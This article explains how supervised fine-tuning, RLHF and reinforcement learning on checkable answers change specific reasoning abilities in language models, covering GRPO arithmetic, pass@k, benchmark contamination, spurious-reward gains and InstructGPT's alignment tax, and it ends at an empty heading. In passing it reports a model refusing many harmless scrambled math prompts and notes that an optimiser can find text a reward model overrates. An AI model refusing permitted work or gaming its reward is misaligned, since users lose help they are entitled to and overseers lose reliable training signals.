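# How fine-tuning and RLHF affect specific reasoning capabilities in large language models

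## What do fine-tuning and RLHF change in a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers build it in two phases. In pretraining, they adjust the network's weights, which are billions of numbers, until it predicts a vast body of mostly web text well. The result is called a base model. Any later change to the weights is called post-training, and much of the deliberate work on reasoning happens in this phase. Reasoning here means taking several steps to get from what a problem states to a conclusion, as in a proof, a program or a diagnosis.

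Post-training has made models much better reasoners overall, but it is less clear whether it can fix one specific weakness. A model may solve most of the problems in a textbook and still apply one rule of inference wrongly, or lose track whenever it has to list all the cases. Whether further training can fix such a fault, and how it affects the model's other abilities, depends in part on how each method turns examples or rewards into changes in the weights.

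A base model only continues text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, Lambert (2025) prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a treaty on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of Llama 3.1, answers in two sentences with the name and the dates of the presidency. Both models evidently had the fact, and post-training changed how the model responded. Lambert thinks light post-training generally draws out abilities the base model already has, but expects this description to fit less well as developers spend more compute on post-training. For DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, reinforcement learning took 147,000 GPU hours, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining, and reinforcement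 learning's share of training compute has grown since.

Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. At first, people elicited it with prompts, such as asking the model to go step by step. But Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, note that prompting affects the model only during use and gives unstable results. Developers therefore moved to training models on written reasoning, which builds the habit into their weights.

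### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers. Each example pairs a prompt $x$ with a target $y$, and for reasoning the target is a chain of thought followed by the final answer. Training minimises

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\,\sum_{t} -\log \pi_\theta\big(y^n_t \mid x^n, y^n_1, \dots, y^n_{t-1}\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $N$ for the number of examples, $n$ for one of them, and $\pi_\theta$ for the probability that the model gives to the example's next token after the prompt and the tokens before it. A token to which the model already gave probability 0.99 adds about 0.01 to the loss. One to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. So training pushes hardest where the example departs from what the model would have written.

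Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the pretraining loss on different data. The one change that matters here, Lambert explains, is that developers mask the prompt, so the model learns to write answers rather than predict questions. Every token in the answer counts equally, so the token that carries the decisive inference has the same weight as the "therefore" before it. Many of the refinements that Yu and colleagues survey weight tokens or whole examples unequally, but mostly based on the model's loss or confidence. A low-confidence token is not necessarily part of the rule that the model gets wrong. The survey also lists severe overfitting and limited generalisation among the known weaknesses of plain SFT.

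### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) requires someone to write the right answers, while reinforcement learning requires only a score for answers the model writes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a model that predicts which answers people prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic recipe, which OpenAI used to turn the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

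They began with SFT. A team of about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on a set of about 13,000 prompts. Next came comparisons. For another set, of 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's responses, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. On these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, a language model altered so that it puts out a single number $r(x,y)$ for a prompt and a response. For each pair, with $y_w$ the response that the labeler preferred and $y_l$ the other, the loss is

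$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The predicted chance that a labeler prefers $y_w$ depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when $y_w$ scores one point higher.

In the last step people drop out. The model answered prompts from a third set of 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifted the weights so as to raise

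$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

The second term is a penalty for drifting from the SFT model, which is where training starts. The penalty grows as the trained model gives more probability to responses that were unlikely under the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Without some such restraint, the optimiser can find text that the reward model scores highly but that people would not like.

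The reward model is a rough stand-in for human judgment. Ouyang and colleagues report that their labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and that reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside their training data about 70% of the time, which is respectable given how often people disagree. But the reward model predicts which responses labelers prefer, so a valid inference raises the score only to the extent that labelers notice it and care about it.

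### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

A program can check the answers to many reasoning problems, so training on them doesn't require a model of preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) for training that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a checking function. Lambert gives the example of adding up all the primes below 20. The model writes out its working and puts its final answer in a marked box. A short program extracts the answer, compares it with 77, and returns 1 if they match or 0 if they don't. For code, the check is usually a set of unit tests.

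In the formula above, $r$ becomes 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the drift penalty can stay. *DéjàQ* (2026) writes the objective this way. Other projects drop the penalty, as *AgentMath* (2025) does to give the model more room to explore. Training typically starts from a model that has already gone through SFT, and it can repeat the same problems far more often than SFT does. Lambert contrasts one or two passes through the data in ordinary instruction tuning with hundreds or thousands in RLVR.

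*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a checker removes the gap between the learned reward and the true goal, but reduces the feedback to a single bit. A model may write ten thousand tokens of working and receive only a 0 as feedback.

### A worked GRPO step

How does one bit become a change in the weights? The method in most of the reasoning studies is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). PPO needs a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an answer ought to score. GRPO does without it. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same question and measures each against the rest:

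$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training raises the probability of every token in answer $i$ when the answer's advantage, $\hat{A}_i$, is positive, and lowers it when the advantage is negative. It also limits how much a single update can change any token's probability.

If only the first of four answers to a problem is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for the correct answer and 0.0625 for each wrong one. They average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is about 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58, so the four advantages sum to zero.

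Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that with right-or-wrong rewards the whole update for a problem has a simple form. It points from the average wrong answer towards the average right one, and the standard deviation is the factor that scales it. For groups of four this gives:

| Correct answers out of 4 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer | Scale of the update |
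|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0 | none | 0 |

The top row matters most for repairing a weakness. If all four answers fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. The drift penalty may still move the model back towards its starting point, but the rewards don't move it in any new direction. This is common in practice. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of eight-answer groups with no signal at 44%, including groups where all eight answers are right. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight answers fail in about two thirds of groups.

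Larger groups of sampled answers help when successes are rare. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per question. No group size helps if the chance of success is zero, because an ability that the model never shows cannot earn a reward. The model would have to acquire that ability another way, such as through SFT on demonstrations or through easier problems where part of the ability already earns a reward. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning therefore only makes existing abilities more reliable.

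### Why these methods are global

SFT, PPO and GRPO look quite different as described so far, but *DeepSeekMath* writes their updates in one form:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|} c_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\right]$$

Here $q$ is a question, $o$ is an answer, and $c_t$ is a coefficient that sets how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of token $t$. In SFT, the coefficient is always 1 and the answers come from a fixed set of examples. In GRPO, the coefficient is the advantage, apart from the drift term, and the model generates the answers. Both methods are global mainly in the sense that the gradient covers all the weights being trained, $\theta$. The same weights are used for arithmetic, deduction, translation and small talk, and the formula doesn't single out those behind a particular rule of inference.

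The second sense concerns the text. In GRPO with a reward for the final answer, every token of an answer receives the same advantage. Suppose one of the three failed answers in the example listed all the cases correctly but made a mistake in the last addition. The correct list would receive the same −0.58 as the mistake. Averaging over many samples corrects much of this, because a step that appears more often in right answers than in wrong ones gains on balance. Training therefore still provides a signal about individual steps, though a noisy one. But averaging does not correct the credit given to a bad step that usually leads to the right answer.

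Rewarding individual steps would help. *DeepSeekMath* also tried process supervision, in which another model scores each step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. This identifies where in the text the fault lies, but the correction still changes shared weights. It also reintroduces a learned scoring model, which makes errors. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* describes getting partial credit from a checking program without such a model as the defining open gap in the method.

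Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction $BA$, where $B$ is a tall thin matrix and $A$ a short wide one. The model then computes with $W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 16, this means training 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or under 1% as many. Fine-tuning therefore takes fewer computing resources, and the correction is easy to store, remove or combine with others. But the correction applies to every input that passes through the matrix, so training fewer numbers does not confine the change to particular inputs.

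### The charge that training treats reasoning as one skill

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reforming the Mechanism* that researchers typically treat reasoning as one "monolithic skill" and train it broadly, which is wasteful and cannot target specific errors. In their example, a model has correctly stored the fact that a brain aneurysm will show up on a CT scan as bleeding or swelling, but it still concludes from the absence of bleeding that there is no aneurysm. The inference is invalid because the scan may show swelling.

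Outcome rewards would have trouble correcting this fault. Most people whose scans show no bleeding have no aneurysm, so on realistic training questions the faulty rule would usually lead to the right answer and be rewarded. Questions written to expose the rule would fix that, but someone would have to know about the fault already to write them. Lei and colleagues add that broad training is expensive and spends effort on patterns of inference the model already handles well. They propose editing the faulty pattern directly in the weights.

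Fine-tuning and RLHF seem to change weights that a model shares across tasks, but the effects need not be equally broad. A change to shared weights can still alter behaviour mainly on inputs like those in training. Lambert even writes that "RL can be done surgically", citing *Tulu 3*, which reports that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers raised scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, while performance on other tasks was maintained.

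The largest developers also no longer train everything in one go. In several recent recipes that Lambert describes, they train separate specialist models after a shared round of SFT, then distil them into one by training a single student model to match them all. Kimi K3 had nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 more than ten. But these examples concern whole domains, and a steady average on other benchmarks could hide considerable changes in individual scores. Neither example shows whether training can correct one rule of inference without affecting related rules.

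Researchers also sometimes use "RLHF" for training that doesn't rely on human preferences. Lei and colleagues name RLHF as a standard way to improve reasoning, but the work they cite includes research on checkable answers. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a review, likewise calls GRPO "an RLHF method". This loose usage is understandable, since the objective is nearly the same and GRPO accepts a reward from any source. In *DeepSeekMath*, the reward came from a trained model, as in RLHF, but that model's training labels were based on whether answers were correct, not on human preferences.

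From here on, RLHF means only training against a model of human preferences, and RL on checkable answers means training against a checker. The two give different rewards and may well affect reasoning differently, but their effects are hard to tell apart in a finished model because developers often use both. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a pipeline with four stages: SFT on a small set of example conversations, a round of RL, a second round of SFT on reasoning and other material, and a final round of RL for helpfulness and harmlessness. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, the first RL round used only rule-based rewards, and preference models were first used in the last round. To separate the effects of these stages, researchers need the intermediate versions of the model or experiments that apply one method at a time, because comparing the base model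 with the released one shows only the combined effect.

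## How is one reasoning ability measured apart from the others?

Researchers measure the effect of a training stage by comparing scores from before and after it. Most reasoning scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, MATH-500 and AIME contain competition mathematics, and other benchmarks contain programming exercises, logic puzzles or science questions. Researchers report the share of correct answers and usually treat it as a measure of an ability, such as "mathematical reasoning".

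Several of these scores are already too high to show much further improvement. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) describes the best models as approaching saturation on GSM8K, MATH and AIME. In *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o scored 98.8% and DeepSeek-R1 100% on ProntoQA, a set of five-step deductions, when simply asked the questions. Even OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model, averages about 70% on the 2024 and 2026 AIME exams, according to *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026). A model can also score near 100% while misapplying a rule that the questions rarely require.

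### What a final answer hides

Suppose a group pays exactly €60 to enter a museum where adults pay €7 and children €4, and children may enter only with an adult. What is the largest number of people that could be in the group? A solver has to list the combinations that cost €60: 15 children, 4 adults with 8 children, or 8 adults with 1 child. The entry rule excludes the first, so the largest possible group has 4 + 8 = 12 people.

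A model that ignores the rule answers 15. One that overlooks the middle combination answers 9, and one that adds badly might answer 11. All three score 0, though they need different fixes. Worse, a model that leaves groups without adults off its list answers 12 and scores 1, even though the list was incomplete and the model never had to apply the rule.

A model's average accuracy on multi-step tasks doesn't show which step it gets wrong, even over many questions. If a task takes five steps and errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time solves 77% of tasks. A model that is perfect at four of the steps and gets the fifth right 77% of the time has the same score, but only this second model has a specific weakness to repair.

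Multiple-choice questions add another difficulty because flawed reasoning is more likely to reach the right answer by accident when there are only a few options (*Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, 2026).

Researchers can instead write questions that each test one skill, as Bai and colleagues do for five skills, but they then need a taxonomy of skills. Testing a repair to a faulty reasoning pattern also requires more than one score, because the repair should fix every case of that pattern (generality) and leave other patterns unchanged (locality).

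### Pass@k

A single accuracy figure also doesn't distinguish between a model that solves half the problems every time and one that solves every problem half the time. Pass@k helps here. It is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct. To estimate it, researchers sample $n$ answers, where $n$ is at least $k$, count the $c$ correct ones and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

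The fraction is the share of all possible selections of $k$ answers that contain no correct one. With 5 correct answers in 100 samples, pass@1 is 1 − 95/100, or 0.05. For pass@10, the fraction is the chance that all five correct answers are among the 90 left out:

$$\frac{90 \cdot 89 \cdot 88 \cdot 87 \cdot 86}{100 \cdot 99 \cdot 98 \cdot 97 \cdot 96} \approx 0.584$$

So pass@10 is about 0.42. The shortcut $1 - 0.95^{10}$ gives 0.40, and it is too low on average because it treats the observed 5% success rate as exact. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

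A model's pass@1, the share of its answers that are correct, can be much lower than its pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, the small model Qwen3-1.7B had a pass@1 of 43.8% on AIME 2024 and a pass@8 of 76.7%. This suggests the model is unreliable more than incapable, at least where answers are hard to guess. On true-or-false questions, ten random guesses include the right answer 99.9% of the time. Pass@k also doesn't check the reasoning behind an answer. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes a Bayesian alternative.

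### FineLogic: scoring the steps

Zhou and colleagues built FineLogic, a framework that evaluates a model's reasoning steps as well as its answer. The first of its three measures is ordinary accuracy on four sets of deduction problems. The largest set, FLD, has 1,100 problems needing up to 19 steps. Its sentences are deliberately odd ("This wormhole shines chemoimmunology"), so knowledge of the world helps little.

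The second measure is the soundness of each step. A step is valid if it follows from its premises, relevant if a later step uses its conclusion, and atomic if it applies exactly one rule. GPT-4.1-mini judged validity and atomicity, and its judgments were over 98% accurate on 200 steps that the researchers checked by hand. A solution counts as valid, relevant or atomic only if every step is.

For the third measure, the researchers froze the model and trained simple classifiers, called probes, on its internal activations. They used one probe to test how many steps before the end they could predict the correct answer. They used others to test whether the activations showed which facts were necessary and which were redundant, and which steps already followed and which did not yet.

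They used these measures to compare four kinds of SFT data, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 9,500 FLD problems and 3,200 from ProntoQA. One format gave the solutions in plain English. The "structured" format defined symbols, translated the facts into formal logic and then derived the conclusion. The "filtered" format was the same but left out unnecessary facts, and the "direct" format used symbols without defining them. The table gives the results for Llama, in percent. The first row shows the model before this training, with worked examples in its prompt.

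| Training format | FLD accuracy | Multi-LogiEval accuracy | All steps valid | All steps relevant | All steps atomic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 59.4 | 4.5 | 17.4 | 1.6 |
| Plain English | 67.5 | 71.3 | 40.9 | 8.5 | 13.0 |
| Structured | 63.2 | 59.7 | 35.0 | 15.4 | 24.7 |
| Filtered | 66.7 | 50.8 | 21.8 | 16.9 | 12.4 |
| Direct | 52.8 | 53.9 | 33.7 | 10.2 | 25.1 |

Only training in plain English clearly improved performance on Multi-LogiEval, which was not in the training data. Zhou and colleagues emphasise larger gains, such as from 31.7% to 67.5% on FLD, because they compare with the untrained model without worked examples. They attribute the advantage of English to pretraining on mostly natural language.

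Validity and relevance moved in opposite directions, so accuracy alone would have shown only an improvement. Training Llama on plain English multiplied the share of fully valid solutions by nine but halved the share that were fully relevant, meaning they had no superfluous steps. In Qwen, the fully valid share rose from 10.1% to 27.6%, while the fully relevant share fell from 35.1% to 5.4%.

The step scores can also be misleading. A judge that assesses 98% of steps correctly would wrongly reject about a quarter of flawless 15-step solutions. The scores may also favour the fine-tuned models, which had practised writing numbered deductions. This may partly explain why GPT-4o wrote fully valid solutions only 7.6% of the time, despite its 58.3% accuracy on FLD.

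The ranking of the formats is uncertain too. On FLD problems of 16 to 19 steps, longer than any in training, Llama scored 46.0% after training on plain English and 62.5% after training on filtered symbols, but Qwen scored higher with English than with the symbolic formats at every length. The scores by length also don't quite match the overall ones. The English-trained Llama's overall score is given as 67.5%, but its scores by length allow at most 66.6%, even if it answered all 100 "unknown" questions, which have no length, correctly. Small differences between formats therefore deserve little weight.

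Probing showed less change. The correct answer became readable 8.0 steps before the end in the original Llama and 8.5 steps before the end after training on English. In Qwen, this changed from 8.6 to 8.2. Zhou and colleagues conclude that SFT mainly improves how models generate their steps and does little to help them settle on the answer early. The Qwen results fit this well. But in Llama, the score of the probe for which steps already followed rose from 32.0% to 51.5%, so some internal tracking of the proof seems to have improved as well. A probe trained on the right labels may also learn the task itself instead of detecting what the model can do, an old objection that Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) revisit in *Probe with Participation Trophies*.

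### Test questions in the training data

The web text used in pretraining includes many benchmarks along with their solutions, so a model can recall an answer without working it out. To test for this contamination, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the questions word for word and correctly answered 53.6% without seeing the rest. Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8% and correctly answered 2.4%. Qwen completed none of the questions in LiveMathBench, which was released after the model.

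This is strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen much of MATH-500. A model's failure to reproduce the original wording would be weaker evidence that a test is clean, since the model could have learned from a paraphrase. Newer questions and automatically generated ones are safer. Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic expressions of up to 20 steps for this purpose.

### Variation between runs

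AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, and found that scores on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15%. Averaging several answers per question reduces this variation but doesn't eliminate it. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Qwen3-1.7B's average over eight answers ranged from 42.9% to 47.5% on AIME 2024 across three seeds, while its average over four contests stayed between 34.0% and 35.3%. Sampling more answers also doesn't remove the error from having few questions. For a model that would solve half of all such problems, the choice of 30 questions alone gives a standard error of about 9 points.

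Training runs vary as well, and researchers repeat them less often because they cost more. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three runs of one recipe for reasoning in Greek, identical except for the seed. The average scores were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, while the logic scores varied much more, at 56.2%, 35.6% and 54.0%. A researcher who had only the first two runs could easily have concluded that some change in the recipe had damaged logical reasoning. In the second run, the model also failed to write the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% in the others, so formatting failures may explain part of the drop in the logic score.

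Noise is a serious problem for studies of a single reasoning ability. If training improves one weak ability, the gain should appear in the benchmark's subscore for that ability, but subscores are noisier than the total because they are based on fewer questions. These studies therefore need several training runs for each method and enough questions on the target ability.

### Rewording the questions

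If a model has learned a method, changing the names and numbers in a problem shouldn't matter much. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates, generated 50 versions of each, and tested 25 models. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores across the 50 sets were more than 12 points apart, and most models did better on the original questions than on the new versions. Changing numbers lowered scores more than changing names. In a separate test, adding a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer lowered scores by up to 65%. The researchers hypothesised that current models replicate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot do genuine logical reasoning.

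Later work has weakened part of that case. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) re-tested 20 of the models with a statistical method that allows for some templates being harder than others. Performance changed significantly in only 8 models, even before correcting for running 20 tests. The new versions of the questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported. Allowing for the larger numbers removed the effect in four of the 8 models.

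Długosz and colleagues then varied the prompt to find out what was failing. The small model phi-2 still did worse on the new versions when the examples in its prompt were reworded, but the drop disappeared when it wrote code for a computer to run, which suggests its weakness was arithmetic. For gemma-2b, the drop disappeared when the prompt's examples listed the known quantities under a heading, which suggests it had trouble keeping track of what each number referred to. The researchers call these explanations hypotheses, but taking over one part of the task at a time and checking whether the fault disappears is a good approach.

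Their reanalysis covers only older open models with under 30 billion parameters, and it leaves out the irrelevant clauses, which caused the largest drops. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) still found a drop in every model it tested on GSM-Symbolic. On the same 100 problems, *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) found that stronger models coped with most changes of format and wording but did badly when the right response was to say that the question's premise was impossible.

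Golikov and colleagues altered AIME problems more drastically, for example by reversing the words or writing the text in a zigzag, and told the models how to decode them. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly kept their accuracy, while Claude 4.6 Opus refused many of the prompts. Accuracy in open models fell by up to 54% on average. A model could fail this test because it couldn't unscramble the text or because it couldn't solve the problem, and answers longer than 32,000 tokens also counted as wrong. So the researchers also gave models several ordinary problems in a row and scored only the last. Open models from 7 to 120 billion parameters did worse as the number of earlier problems grew, which suggests that their own previous working interfered.

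*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) gives examples of frontier models that still lose accuracy on altered olympiad problems, but these are selected cases and don't show how common the failures are.

### Gains from random rewards

A higher benchmark score after reinforcement learning does not necessarily show that the model learned from the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and rewarded answers at random, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points. Rewarding a particular wrong answer to each question raised the score by 24.1 points, and rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing from random or wrong-answer rewards, or got worse.

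Shao and colleagues traced the gain partly to Qwen's existing tendency to write Python in its solutions, even though it couldn't run the code. Before training, about 65% of its solutions contained Python. Those solutions were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with spurious rewards, the share containing Python rose to about 90% or more.

Random rewards can strengthen a habit even though, on average, they should push no answer up or down. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can move a token's probability. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the limit is 20%, so for a token at probability 0.85 the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. The lower limit can stop a fall, but the upper limit has no effect because no probability can exceed 1. Random pushes therefore tend to raise tokens that are already likely. At probability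 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the pushes roughly cancel.

Wu and colleagues think this mainly brought out memorised answers in Qwen. On arithmetic problems they generated, correct rewards gave steady gains, while random rewards gave unstable and unreliable results. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that spurious rewards make Qwen2.5 switch to retrieving stored answers.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) disputes both explanations. The researchers derive bounds on the clipping effect and argue that it is too small to provide a learning signal. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. In their account, random rewards do less damage to a model that is usually right, because it produces fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

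Mao and colleagues have since found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, where memory of a test set can't help. They took two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of ordinary pretraining and one from soon after training moved on to more selective data, and trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards. In the best of 16 runs, the later version rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but its average gain was 4.5 points, compared with 0.6 for the earlier version. Since the training was identical, the difference must lie in the models themselves. In another experiment, they replaced the questions with random tokens. The best run still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% when the instruction to solve a maths problem was left in place, but no score passed 23% without it.

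*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, calls the question open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. Contamination now seems to explain much of the effect for Qwen on MATH-500, but not all of it. Whatever the cause, a study that credits a reward with teaching a skill should include a run with random rewards, use more than one model family and test on questions that the model can't have seen. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the Qwen model, Shao and colleagues found that rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage over the weaker rewards, which changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

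### Comparing a base model with its tuned version

The starting score can also be misleading, because it depends on the prompt. In a later post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same team reports that an irrelevant prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score before RL by 19.4% over the default prompt. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template substantially lowered the accuracy of Qwen's base models, and that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from RL only restored the score it had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu propose that a model said to reason better after RL should at least beat its base model when the base model is given worked examples in the prompt, which are easy to add.

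Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, raise the more basic objection that a base model's wrong answer may show either a failure of reasoning or only that the model wasn't following the instruction to answer correctly. They call this the instruction-following confound. A base model only continues text, so it may follow an exam question with a wrong answer and an explanation of the mistake, as a textbook might.

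In one experiment, 13 base models completed 7,600 pairs of arguments. One argument in each pair was valid: "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,". The other replaced the second premise with "Sam made dinner", which doesn't establish whether Ann had lunch. Most models completed both arguments with whichever half of the first sentence had not yet been repeated. This gave a valid conclusion in the first case, "Sam made dinner", and an invalid one in the second, "Ann had lunch". On a test containing only valid arguments, these models would have appeared to use modus ponens, the rule that "if A then B" and "A" together imply "B".

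The experiment shows convincingly that a base model can get right answers by copying a pattern. It doesn't show that post-training fixes this, because Chan and colleagues ran no tuned models on the same pairs. They accept that base scores are often useful for predicting scores after post-training, but object that the difference between the two scores combines gains in reasoning with gains in instruction-following.

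Worked examples in the prompt reduce the confound, but Chan and colleagues warn that a model may merely imitate the examples' format. A cleaner way to study one reasoning ability is to start with a model that already follows instructions, train one copy on the target skill and another on unrelated material of the same format and length, and compare the two. Including invalid arguments that look like the valid ones then helps distinguish a learned rule from a copied pattern.

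## What does training on human preferences do to reasoning?

Developers introduced RLHF to make models more useful to people, not to make them reason better. The reward depends on which answers labelers prefer, so RLHF could improve or weaken reasoning as a side effect. InstructGPT provides some of the best early evidence, because Ouyang and colleagues published scores for the base model, an SFT model and the RLHF models on the same tests.

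### Benchmark losses

RLHF lowered InstructGPT's scores on several standard benchmarks, an effect known as an "alignment tax". One of them was DROP, where the model must count, sort or do arithmetic to answer questions about a paragraph, such as which age group in a city is the second largest. The table gives scores out of 100 for the largest model, with worked examples in the prompt. The last column shows scores for a version of RLHF that also included training on pretraining text.

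| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| SQuADv2 (reading) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 79.8 | 77.9 | 65.4 | 78.8 |
| RTE (whether a conclusion follows from a passage) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| TruthfulQA (true and informative answers) | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

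The RLHF model scored 8 points lower than the SFT model on DROP, 14 lower on SQuADv2, and 12.5 lower on WSC, although the WSC drop is only 13 of 104 questions. It did about as well on RTE and gave nearly three times as many true and informative answers on TruthfulQA, so an average over these tests would have hidden most of these changes.

The prompt affects which training stage seems to cause the loss. Without worked examples, the DROP score was 27.5 for GPT-3, 15.8 for the SFT model and 13.1 for the RLHF model, so most of that loss came with SFT. Some of it may also be due to answer format. DROP scores an answer by its word overlap with a short reference, such as "25 to 44", so a model that puts the same answer in a full sentence can lose more than half the points. The comparison is also inexact because RLHF started from a different version of the SFT model, trained with two passes through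 the demonstrations instead of 16 and with some pretraining text mixed in.

To counter these losses, the researchers also trained the model to predict text from GPT-3's pretraining data alongside each RLHF update, using eight times as many pretraining examples as RLHF episodes. This recovered most of the losses, though the score on DROP without worked examples rose only to 15.2. In a small version of the model, the losses on DROP and SQuADv2 remained even when the researchers raised the drift penalty to 100 times its usual strength. This is probably because the penalty measures drift only on the prompts used in RLHF, which rarely resemble DROP.

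Later studies mostly found smaller losses. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), which introduced the chatbot Sparrow, reports no significant change on the 14,041 questions of MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) tested methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. It found clear gains on DROP, but most of these methods caused slight losses on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

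Training may reduce mathematical ability more than other abilities. In *Trustworthy Alignment of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), one model lost less than 1% on six benchmarks, but GSM8K scores fell noticeably in all three models. The study rewarded trustworthiness, so this isn't RLHF in the strict sense. SFT lowered the GSM8K scores even more.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 before and after RLHF on multiple-choice exam questions. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam abilities come mainly from pretraining. But scores rose on some exams and fell on others, so RLHF may have changed individual abilities even though the average barely changed.

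### Confidence

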